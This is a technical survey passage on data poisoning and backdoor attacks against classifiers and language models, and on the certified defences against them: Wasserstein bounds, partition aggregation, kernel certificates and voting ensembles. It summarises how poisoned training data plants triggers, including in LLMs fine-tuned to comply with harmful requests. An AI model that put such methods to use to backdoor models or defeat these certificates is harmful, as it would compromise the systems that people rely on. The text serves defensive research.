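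$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\,\big|\,Z\in\text{group}\big]\ \le\ \frac{C}{m}$$

No better limit follows from C alone, because a model could have all of its loss on this group and none elsewhere. The table uses C = 0.05. The last column is the limit divided by 0.69, the lowest loss a misclassified example can have.

| Share of clean inputs, m | Limit on the group's average loss | Limit on its error rate |
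|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 7% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 72% |
| 1% | 5 | none |
| 0.01% | 500 | none |

The last row corresponds to one image in a test set of 10,000. In a targeted attack, the attacker slightly alters some training images so that the model misclassifies one particular image, which the attacker doesn't need to alter. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tested such an attack on a classifier whose last layer they retrained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, and it succeeded in all 20 trials. With the loss capped at 6.9, as in earlier examples, an error on one image in 10,000 adds at most 0.0007 to the average.

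A backdoor is even harder to limit this way, because if clean data never contain the trigger, m is zero and the clean risk puts no limit on the loss for triggered inputs.

### A spam filter with a certificate and a backdoor

A small example shows that robust training can itself produce a model with a backdoor. Half of the clean emails are legitimate and half are spam, and each email has two features. The first is 1 for legitimate mail and −1 for spam, and the second is 0 for every clean email. The attacker picks spam emails making up 0.01% of the training set, sets their second feature to 4 and relabels them as legitimate.

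The trainer uses logistic regression without an intercept and counts a changed label as a distance of κ = 1. Each poisoned email is therefore at distance 4 + 1 = 5 from its original, so a W₁ radius of 0.0005 covers the attack. The worst-case loss is the average training loss plus 0.0005 times the length of the weight vector. This sum is lowest at weights of about 7.57 and 2.07.

| Quantity | Value |
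|---|---|
| Certificate | 0.0045 |
| Loss on clean emails | 0.0005 |
| Error rate on clean emails | 0% |
| Loss on spam with the trigger | 1.11 |
| Error rate on spam with the trigger | 100% |

The certificate is correct, and no other weights would give a lower one. But the filter lets through every spam email with the trigger, because the second feature adds 8.3 to the score and the first subtracts only 7.6. If the trigger had been 2 instead of 4, the penalty would have kept the second weight just low enough for the filter to catch the triggered spam. So regularization can block a weak trigger, but the certificate doesn't show whether it has.

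Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a general condition for when a learner is vulnerable to this. They define memorization capacity as the number of irrelevant sets of inputs to which a model class can assign arbitrary labels while still classifying essentially all clean data correctly. In the example, emails with a nonzero second feature are such a set. For learners that minimize training error, a backdoor of the kind they define is possible if and only if the model class has memorization capacity for inputs carrying one of the allowed triggers. Linear classifiers have no such capacity when the clean data fill the whole input space, but they have plenty when the data occupy only a few of many dimensions. With enough unused dimensions, even a trigger in a random direction works.

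Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to how strong a backdoor is. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analyse regularized linear classifiers in high dimensions, with a trigger of size α in training and a fixed trigger at test time. For squared loss, the weight that the model puts on the trigger's direction is approximately

$$h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{B+C'\alpha^2}$$

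where A, B and C′ are positive and depend on the data, the poisoned fraction and the regularization. This weight peaks at α = √(B/C′) and then falls, while clean accuracy keeps rising. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to fit that they hardly affect the model. Flynn and colleagues saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison. The bound on the attack's W₁ distance, meanwhile, grows in proportion to α. Past the peak, a defender therefore needs a larger radius for an attack that does less harm by either measure.

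### A constant number of documents and a shrinking radius

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

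The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and totalled 420,000. We now weight documents by length and keep the earlier distance of 1 between different documents, so the W₁ radius that covers the attack equals the poisoned share of the training tokens. The last column below multiplies this radius by the earlier cap of 15.4 on the loss per token.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share, and radius | Added to the bound on clean loss |
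|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 0.0005 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 0.00002 |

The backdoor works equally well in both models, although by this measure the larger one is more than 20 times better protected. If the required number of documents stays constant, the radius shrinks towards zero as datasets grow, so the certificate gets tighter but the attack gets no harder. This is consistent with an earlier theorem by Manoj and Blum, in which the number of poisoned examples that suffices depends on the complexity of the model class and the attacker's desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data.

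Souly and colleagues found the same thing in fine-tuning. When they backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. Model size may even help the attacker, since *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, which covers 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports that larger models learn harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily.

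The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is probably not constant in every setting. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000, and concludes that the percentage matters instead. However, both datasets were 40% poison, far above 0.00016%, and the result would be the same if 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough. A more serious uncertainty is whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this for their 250 documents, and in a related experiment a language-switching backdoor slowly weakened under further training on clean text.

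### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Adding clean data lowers the poisoned fraction, which lowers the Wasserstein radius and usually the certified bound on average loss. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data also creates the backdoor.

In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, never answered in German after fine-tuning on these lists alone. Adding 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users reduced the poisoned fraction from 100% to 4.8%, but after fine-tuning on this mixture, Qwen3-8B answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

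The researchers also tested a small network on MNIST. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. Every training set also contained 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The researchers wanted to know whether the patch would also make the network classify those other digits as 7.

| | Poison and other digits only | With 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 added |
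|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fraction | 20% | 4.3% |
| Added to the clean-loss bound by counting | 1.38 | 0.30 |
| Patched 5, 6, 8 and 9 classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The counting term falls by more than three quarters, while the backdoor becomes six times as likely to work on these digits. The network trained on the smaller dataset was also vulnerable, since the patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4. When the researchers instead added 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the success rate fell to 6.2%, so the effect depends on which clean data the trainer adds.

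Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (writing lists of numbers) always occurs together with the trigger (the name Michael), so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Regularization favours attributing it to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the behaviour then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task rule this explanation out and leave only the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

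$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

The parameters a and c measure how strongly regularization resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. With their illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is consistent with Qwen3-8B needing roughly 500 poisoned lists regardless of the number of clean ones.

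The model is a simplified hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why enough poison sometimes works without clean data. Apart from the MNIST network, the experiments fine-tuned two small language models on poison the researchers built themselves. Even so, a defender who suspects poison and dilutes it with clean examples of the same kind can't assume that a lower certificate means a safer model.

### A radius large enough for the trigger

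The certificate might still be rescued by a larger ball. Farokhi's containment argument also works for clean inputs with the trigger added and their true labels kept, if the radius covers both the poisoning and this later shift. Let w be a radius that covers the poisoning alone, τ the furthest that the trigger moves an input, and V(r) the worst-case loss over a ball of radius r. Then

$$\text{loss on triggered inputs}\ \le\ V(w+\tau)$$

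Assuming that only a fraction s of users' inputs will carry the trigger doesn't improve the bound. A W₁ radius of w + sτ covers the mixture of ordinary and triggered inputs, but the limit on the loss for triggered inputs is then V(w + sτ)/s. This is at least V(w + τ), because V is concave in the W₁ radius and never negative.

The bound is useful only if the trigger is small compared with the distance between classes. If two equally common classes have inputs a W₁ distance S apart, the opponent can move every input halfway towards its partner in the other class, an average distance of S/2. Both classes then have the same distribution of inputs, so no classifier can have an average loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss from guessing. A useful bound therefore requires τ to be below S/2, and usually well below it. In the spam example, S/2 is 1 and the trigger is 4, so no model could have a useful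 certificate for triggered emails.

For images, a better bound counts the poisoned examples and uses distance only for the trigger. If the loss is at most M and the attacker changed at most a fraction β of the examples, then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta;\,x_i+t_i,\,y_i)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|\le\tau}\ell(\theta;\,x_i'+\delta,\,y_i')\ +\ \beta M$$

where tᵢ is the change that the trigger makes to clean image i. For every example the attacker left alone, the triggered image is one of the perturbed images in the maximum, and each of the others can add at most M/n. This bound covers flipped labels as well. With β = 0.01% and M = 6.9, the poison adds only 0.0007, so nearly everything depends on the adversarial training loss at radius τ.

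Typical triggers need a large τ. A patch can change a colour value by up to 255/255, while adversarial training usually allows 8/255. Blending in a second picture at 10% strength changes values by up to 25.5/255. A 3-by-3 patch on an MNIST digit can move it a Euclidean distance of up to 3, while the useful range of Sinha and colleagues' certificate is about 0.1. In text, a three-token trigger is only three edits, but the bound must cover every set of three edits, including those that reverse the meaning.

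#### When the trigger is small enough

In theory, the defender has the advantage when the trigger moves inputs by no more than the class margin. Manoj and Blum prove that, for a linear problem, a training set with enough clean and poisoned examples can then no longer be fitted perfectly at that margin. More generally, they prove that a learner with enough data either obtains a classifier that resists the triggers or finds that the training set is corrupt, provided the learner knows the set of possible triggers and can minimize the adversarial error exactly. A poisoned example pairs a triggered input with the wrong label, while the adversarial error already includes similar inputs with the right label, so a classifier can't fit both. In their trials on MNIST, the adversarial training loss rose with the poisoned fraction.

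Exact minimization and an exact search for the worst perturbation are both demanding assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how to build a model with adversarial examples that no efficient algorithm can find. The attacker there trains the model, which is more power than a poisoner has, but the construction shows that a failed search does not prove that there are no adversarial examples. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) similarly concludes from experiments that finding no adversarial examples that lead to the backdoor's target class is not evidence that the backdoor is absent.

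### Adversarial training by type of trigger

Early experiments suggested that adversarial training makes networks easier to backdoor. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), Weng, Lee and Wu added a small patch to 5% of the training images, all from the target class and correctly labelled. Adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. Interval bound propagation, which trains a network so that its predictions can be certified against small perturbations, also raised the success rate on MNIST, from 36.3% to 92.4%.

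Weng and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the features that each kind of training favours. An adversarially trained network can't rely on faint patterns, so it relies more on a backdoor patch, which predicts the label perfectly and is too strong for the adversary to erase within the perturbation limit. The meta-reviewer of their NeurIPS paper, *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), accepted the phenomenon but preferred the narrower claim that robust models tend to pick up triggers consistent with the class. The narrower claim seems better, since later work found no general trade-off.

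Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied both the trigger and the perturbations used in training. Besides changing colour values, they tried spatial perturbations, which shift pixels slightly. The table combines their CIFAR-10 results with those of Weng and colleagues.

| Source | Trigger | Perturbations in training | Success after ordinary training | Success after adversarial training |
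|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Patch | Colour, 8/255 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| Weng and colleagues | Watermark | Colour, 8/255 | 84.2% | 90.9% |
| Weng and colleagues | Blue removed from a small area | Colour, 8/255 | 33.5% | 72.4% |
| Gao and colleagues | Patch | Spatial | 100% | 3.0% |
| Gao and colleagues | Cartoon blended into the whole image | Colour, 4/255 | 98.5% | 4.6% |
| Gao and colleagues | Slight warping of the image | Colour and spatial | 95.0% | 1.8% |

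The type of perturbation matters more than whether the training is adversarial. Shifting pixels distorts a patch but leaves most of a blended picture intact, and the blended backdoor still worked about 80% of the time. Colour changes disrupt the blended picture more than the patch. When they were limited to 12/255, the patch backdoor still worked every time. At a limit of 16/255 it almost never worked, but clean accuracy dropped to about 70%.

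Since a defender doesn't know the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined the two types. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. They also tested an attack designed to work against adversarial training, and it failed. This is weak evidence of security, because that attack succeeded less than half the time even against ordinary training.

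Like the earlier results on faint noise, these successes go beyond what the bound guarantees. A limit of 16/255 doesn't cover a patch, yet training at that limit removed the backdoor. Adversarial training did not stop a newer attack called Grond, even though Grond's trigger is a special kind of adversarial perturbation. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) found on three CIFAR-10 networks that the training greatly improved accuracy under gradient attacks without reducing the backdoor's success. Either the trigger was within the attacks' limit and the attacks missed it on many images, or it was outside the limit and the measured robustness did not apply to it.

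Adversarial training works better against targeted attacks that make small changes to training images. In Geiping and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training at 8/255 cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5%, even though the attacker could change each colour value by up to 16/255. Clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 77.8%. Their own method, which creates new poisons during training and teaches the network to classify correctly despite them, kept accuracy at 88.6%, and the attack succeeded 10% of the time. For patch triggers, they pasted random pieces of other training images into each image, which cut the success rate from 70–80% to about 26% with almost no loss of accuracy. None of these results is certified, and each attack was tried 20 times, so a 5% success rate means that one attempt succeeded.

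## Other certified defences against poisoning

Certificates for individual predictions can cover the backdoors and targeted attacks that a bound on average loss misses. Most count poisoned examples instead of measuring how far the examples moved. Many also require the defender to train dozens or thousands of models.

### Partition aggregation

Levine and Feizi split the training set into k parts and train a separate network on each. The networks vote on every input, and ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order. A hash function, a fixed rule that depends only on the example, assigns each example to a part. For images, the function adds up the pixel values, divides by k and uses the remainder. An attacker who inserts or deletes one example therefore affects only one part and the network trained on it.

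At worst, that network switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes. If class c wins with n_c votes, the prediction stays the same for any number of insertions and deletions up to

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1\{c'<c\}\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where the indicator adds one vote for any class that would win a tie against c.

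Suppose 34 of 50 networks vote "cat", 12 vote "dog" and 4 vote for other classes, and "cat" wins ties. The gap is 22 votes, so the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same after up to 11 insertions or deletions. Even if 11 votes switch from "cat" to "dog", the count is 23 to 23 and "cat" still wins. Replacing an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, possibly in different parts, so the guarantee covers only five replacements.

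The argument works in both directions, so if the vote gap among networks trained on poisoned data is large enough to withstand the attack, networks trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. A defender can therefore compute the certificate for each input as it arrives, knowing only a limit on the number of poisoned examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* also needs no generalization term, because it compares two predictions on the same input.

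*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting defences also cover backdoor attacks, where the input contains a trigger, as long as the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. The trigger can be any size, whereas a Wasserstein ball has to be large enough to include it.

Training each network on only a small part of the data lowers accuracy. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. An image counts as certified only if the ensemble also classifies it correctly.

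| Parts | Images per part | Accuracy without an attack | Certified for 10 changes | Certified for 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| 250 | 200 | 55.8% | 44.3% | 34.0% |

With k parts, even a unanimous vote tolerates at most k/2 changes, so defending against a larger attack requires more parts and makes each network less accurate. In the earlier experiments with ResNet-18, ordinary training on all the images reached 94.6% accuracy. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn from small samples. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi's ensemble used 1,200 parts of about 50 digits each and was 95.9% accurate. Half of the test images had a certificate for 448 changes, or 0.75% of the training set.

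#### Using each example more than once

Wang, Levine and Feizi improved these figures with finite aggregation, which they introduced in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. They split the data into kd smaller parts, copy each part into d different training sets, and train kd networks. Each network still learns from about 1/k of the data, and a poisoned example still reaches 1/k of the networks.

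The bound improves because those d networks may already disagree. If 60% of them vote "cat" and 30% vote "dog", an attacker who controls all of them can narrow the gap by 1 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.3 units, instead of the 2 assumed in partition aggregation. With k = 50 and d = 32, the share of CIFAR-10 images certified for 10 changes rises from 46.4% to 50.3%, but the defender has to train 1,600 networks.

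Wang and colleagues also measured how much certifying each image individually understates the guaranteed average accuracy. With the training data split into 50 parts, partition aggregation certifies 67.9% of the images individually against one change, while no single change can bring the accuracy below 68.8%. The difference is small, but they computed it only for one change.

Voting schemes may have little room for improvement. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a learner needs m clean examples to classify an input correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/m poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition and finite aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the networks learn from as few examples as possible. Large improvements would then have to come from learners that need less data.

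Scarce data can make partitioning useless. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. When an attacker can poison both labels and links, the defender can split the data into only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions are certified against even one poisoned label or link.

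### Random subsets and random noise

Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data instead of a fixed part. If 1% of the examples are poisoned and each sample contains 100 examples, about 37% of the samples contain no poison. The defender estimates the vote shares from a finite number of models, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty. Wang and colleagues report that bagging certified less than 40% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 poisoned examples, compared with 46% for partition aggregation.

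Rose and Oprea add random noise to the sampled examples, so that their certificate can use limits on both the number of changes and the size of each one. Suppose a sample contains s poisoned images, each moved by at most ε, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The changes then have a combined Euclidean size of at most ε√s, so the total variation distance between the noisy clean and noisy poisoned samples is at most erf(ε√s/(2√2σ)), as in Kumar and colleagues' accuracy bound. The certificate averages this kind of bound over the possible values of s, which is usually small because each sample contains little of the data.

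On MNIST, limiting each change to a Euclidean distance of 1 raised the number of poisoned images the method could tolerate. At a distance of 2, the result was almost the same as for bagging without noise. A 3-by-3 patch can change an image by a distance of up to 3, so the limit helps only with fainter changes.

Rose and Oprea also certified predictions against backdoors on a version of MNIST with only ones and sevens. With 2% of the training images poisoned and a distance limit of 1 for both the poison and the trigger, they certified more than 45% of the predictions. An earlier method that adds noise to the entire training set gave no useful certificate when more than 0.5% of the images were poisoned. However, a model that always answers "1" is right about half the time, and no poison can change its answer. The framework is flexible, but it needed ensembles of 10,000 models for MNIST and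 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

#### Flipped labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed a similar defence against label flips in 2020. They flip each training label at random with a fixed probability and take the consensus prediction over all possible results. For linear classifiers, they can calculate this consensus directly, without training an ensemble. Levine and Feizi report that the method certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 flips.

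Their own version for flipped labels did better. It learns image features from the whole training set without using labels, then trains a simple classifier on the labels in each part. With 1,000 parts of 50 labels, the ensemble was 89.0% accurate and half of the test images were certified against 392 flips, or 0.78% of the labels. The certificate assumes that the attacker did not change the images, since every classifier depends on features learned from all of them.

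### Certificates from neural tangent kernels

The voting certificates assume that one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a network's vote. A defender who can analyse the training process can often show that this control requires more than one poisoned example.

One way to certify a network against poisoning is to study extremely wide networks, which behave like a simpler model whose score for a test input is a weighted sum over the training examples. The weights involve the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on one input changes the output for another. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) uses this simpler form to write the attacker's choice and the resulting training as a single mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables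 must be whole numbers. The attacker can change the features of a fraction of the nodes in a graph, each by a limited amount, and in a backdoor attack can also change the test node.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) extends the approach to flipped labels. An exact certificate gives the largest number of flips that cannot change a prediction, rather than a lower bound on that number, but computing it is practical only for a few hundred labelled examples.

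Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made the exact calculation fast enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10. If regularization is strong enough, every training example gets the same weight regardless of its label. For two classes, the prediction then depends only on the sign of

$$\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,Q(x,x_i)$$

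where yᵢ is +1 or −1 and Q is the kernel. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the sum. Suppose five examples contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, for a total of 1. Flipping the first label lowers the total by twice its contribution, to 0, and flipping the second lowers it to −0.8. The total has to be negative for the prediction to change, so the model tolerates exactly one flip.

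Mohgaonkar and colleagues combine these counts with voting. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, an ensemble with 10 parts tolerated a median of 219 flips, while one with 1,000 parts tolerated only 173. They conclude that a defender may not need to split the data so finely. That seems right for the networks they studied, but the median of 219 is still below the 392 flips that Levine and Feizi reported with 1,000 parts. It also covers only correctly classified images, which makes a high median easier to achieve. The new method has a clearer advantage against larger attacks, where a single model without partitioning had some certified accuracy at up to 1,000 flips, while Levine and Feizi's ensembles certified nothing beyond 500.

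These certificates are exact only for networks of infinite width. With high probability, the output of a network of width w differs from that of the infinite-width network by order ln w/√w. At a width of 1,000, this ratio is still 0.22, and it must be multiplied by an unspecified constant.

### Bounding the loss after removing outliers

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang derived the bound most similar to the Wasserstein bound. Both concern average loss and take the form of a worst-case optimization problem. In their setting, the defender discards every point outside a feasible set 𝓕, for example those too far from the centre of their class, and fits a model with a convex, non-negative loss to the rest.

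Suppose an attacker inserts points into a clean set of n examples until they make up a fraction β of the combined data. If the filter keeps all the clean points, then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\hat\theta;z_i)\ \le\ \min_\theta\Big\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;z_i)+\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\max_{z\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;z)\Big\}$$

Losses are never negative, so the total loss on the clean data is at most the total on the combined data. Training minimizes that combined total, so no other model θ has a lower one. Each poisoned point that passes the filter adds at most the largest loss in 𝓕, and there are β/(1 − β) poisoned points per clean point.

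Computing the right side requires the clean data, so a defender can use it to test a defence in advance but not to certify a model after an attack. The argument also depends on training finding the minimum, and an attacker might steer a neural network towards a bad local minimum. The Wasserstein bound avoids both problems because it is centred on the poisoned data and holds for every θ.

Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method to linear classifiers. For distinguishing ones from sevens in MNIST, they certified a test error of at most 7% when the attacker added 30% more points (β = 23%). The strongest attack they found produced a test error of 4%. The certificate is approximate because it assumes that training and test loss are equal and that filtering the clean data has little effect.

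The filter also used the true centre of each class. When it estimated the centres from the poisoned data instead, an attack of the same size raised the error to 40%, although the digits remained well protected against attacks that added at most 5% more points. Some datasets are vulnerable even when the filter uses the true centres. On IMDB reviews, which have almost 90,000 word features, adding 3% more points raised the error from 12% to 23%.

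### Tracking the parameters through training

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) analyses an ordinary training run instead of changing the learning method. For each parameter, the analysis maintains an interval that contains every value the parameter could reach under any permitted attack. At each training step, it bounds the possible gradients, accounting for poison in the current batch and the effect of earlier poison, and widens the interval accordingly.

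Suppose a parameter lies between 0.9 and 1.1, its gradient could be anything from −2 to 3, and the learning rate is 0.1. The lowest possible new value is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the highest is 1.1 + 0.2 = 1.3. The interval's width has grown from 0.2 to 0.7, and under this rule it can never shrink. After training, a prediction is certified if it is the same for all parameters within the final intervals. These intervals also bound the average loss and the success of a backdoor.

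The defender trains only one model, usually in less than twice the normal time. However, the bound is very loose because the intervals allow every parameter to take its worst value at once, which no real attack could achieve. The bound also weakens quickly in deep networks. Sosnin and colleagues often had to use larger batches or fewer passes through the data to get a useful result. In their comparison on MNIST with flipped labels, their certificate never beat partition aggregation, although that method used 3,000 networks.

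Fine-tuning is a more favourable case. In one experiment, a small network was pre-trained to recognize abnormal retina scans, and its last layers were then fine-tuned on a disease it had not seen. With up to about 600 flipped labels in each batch of 6,000 scans, the certified accuracy stayed above the accuracy before fine-tuning.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) replaces the intervals with a mixed-integer program that represents the training steps exactly. This removes the looseness of the intervals, but solving such programs is NP-hard in general. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also aims for exact certificates.

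### Voting language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* also uses voting to certify text. Models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each token, and all of them continue from the winning token. Since changing a token affects everything after it, the certificate for a passage is the lowest of its tokens' certificates.

Ruling out one harmful token is easier than ruling out every change to the output. Suppose 20 models give 9 votes to one token, 8 to another and 3 to a harmful one. The output changes if a single model switches from the first token to the second, but the harmful token wins outright only if at least five models switch to it.

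In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter language model to call software tools, each on 100 of the 50,000 training examples. For the median test case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the training set, to turn the ensemble's call into a different valid one. Some certificates protect wrong calls, because the ensemble chose the correct tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Each response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds. Running the models in parallel removes the delay but not the extra computation.

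Preference tuning gave weaker results with 20 models. Basic voting certified an average of about six tokens against one altered example, but at most half a token against nine. A run-off between the leading candidates raised the average against one altered example to about eight. Actual attacks did much less damage than these certificates allow. When an attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the ensemble reduced the highest attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

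All of this covers only fine-tuning data. To certify a model against the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining attack, a defender would need at least 500 separately pretrained models. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train their largest model among 500 models would give each 520 million, less than a twentieth of what their smallest model was trained on.

### The defences in common units

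The table gives the size of each attack as a share of the training set. The tasks and guarantees differ, so the rows are not a ranking. Distances are Euclidean.

| Defence | Attack covered | Guarantee | Task | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting changed examples | 0.02% changed | accuracy on clean training data at most 0.02 points below the observed figure | any classifier | 1 |
| Partition aggregation | 0.02% inserted or deleted | 46% of test images correct | CIFAR-10 | 50 |
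| Finite aggregation | 0.02% inserted or deleted | 50% of test images correct | CIFAR-10 | 1,600 |
| Partition aggregation for labels | 0.78% of labels flipped | 50% of test images correct | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 |
| Kernel certificate with voting | 0.44% of labels flipped | half of correct predictions unchanged | CIFAR-10, infinitely wide networks | 10 |
| Bagging with noise | 2% moved by up to 1, trigger up to 1 | over 45% of test images correct | ones and sevens | 10,000 |
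| Outlier removal | 23% inserted | about 93% average accuracy | ones and sevens, linear model | 1 |
| Tracking parameters | about 10% of labels in each batch | accuracy no lower than before fine-tuning | retina scans, two classes | 1 |
| Voting on tool calls | just under 0.5% changed | half of calls cannot become another valid call | language model | 500 |
| Input noise with a W₁ ball | every image moved by 0.25 | accuracy at most 25 points lower | CIFAR-10 | 1 |

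The Wasserstein ball has no advantage over counting and voting when an attacker replaces a few examples or flips a few labels. Its one advantage is that it covers small changes to every example, which counting cannot. With such changes, every part of the training set and every random sample from it consists entirely of altered examples, so the attacker could in principle control every vote.

Two of the alternatives also cover this attack, but on a much smaller scale. Sosnin and colleagues bounded the error of a model of household electricity use when an attacker could slightly alter all of its training data, but the network had only 50 hidden units. The earlier method of adding noise to the whole training set gives a guarantee only up to a limit on the combined Euclidean size of all the changes. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest limit it certified for the 13,007 images of ones and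 sevens was 2. If the changes are spread evenly, each image can move by less than 0.02.
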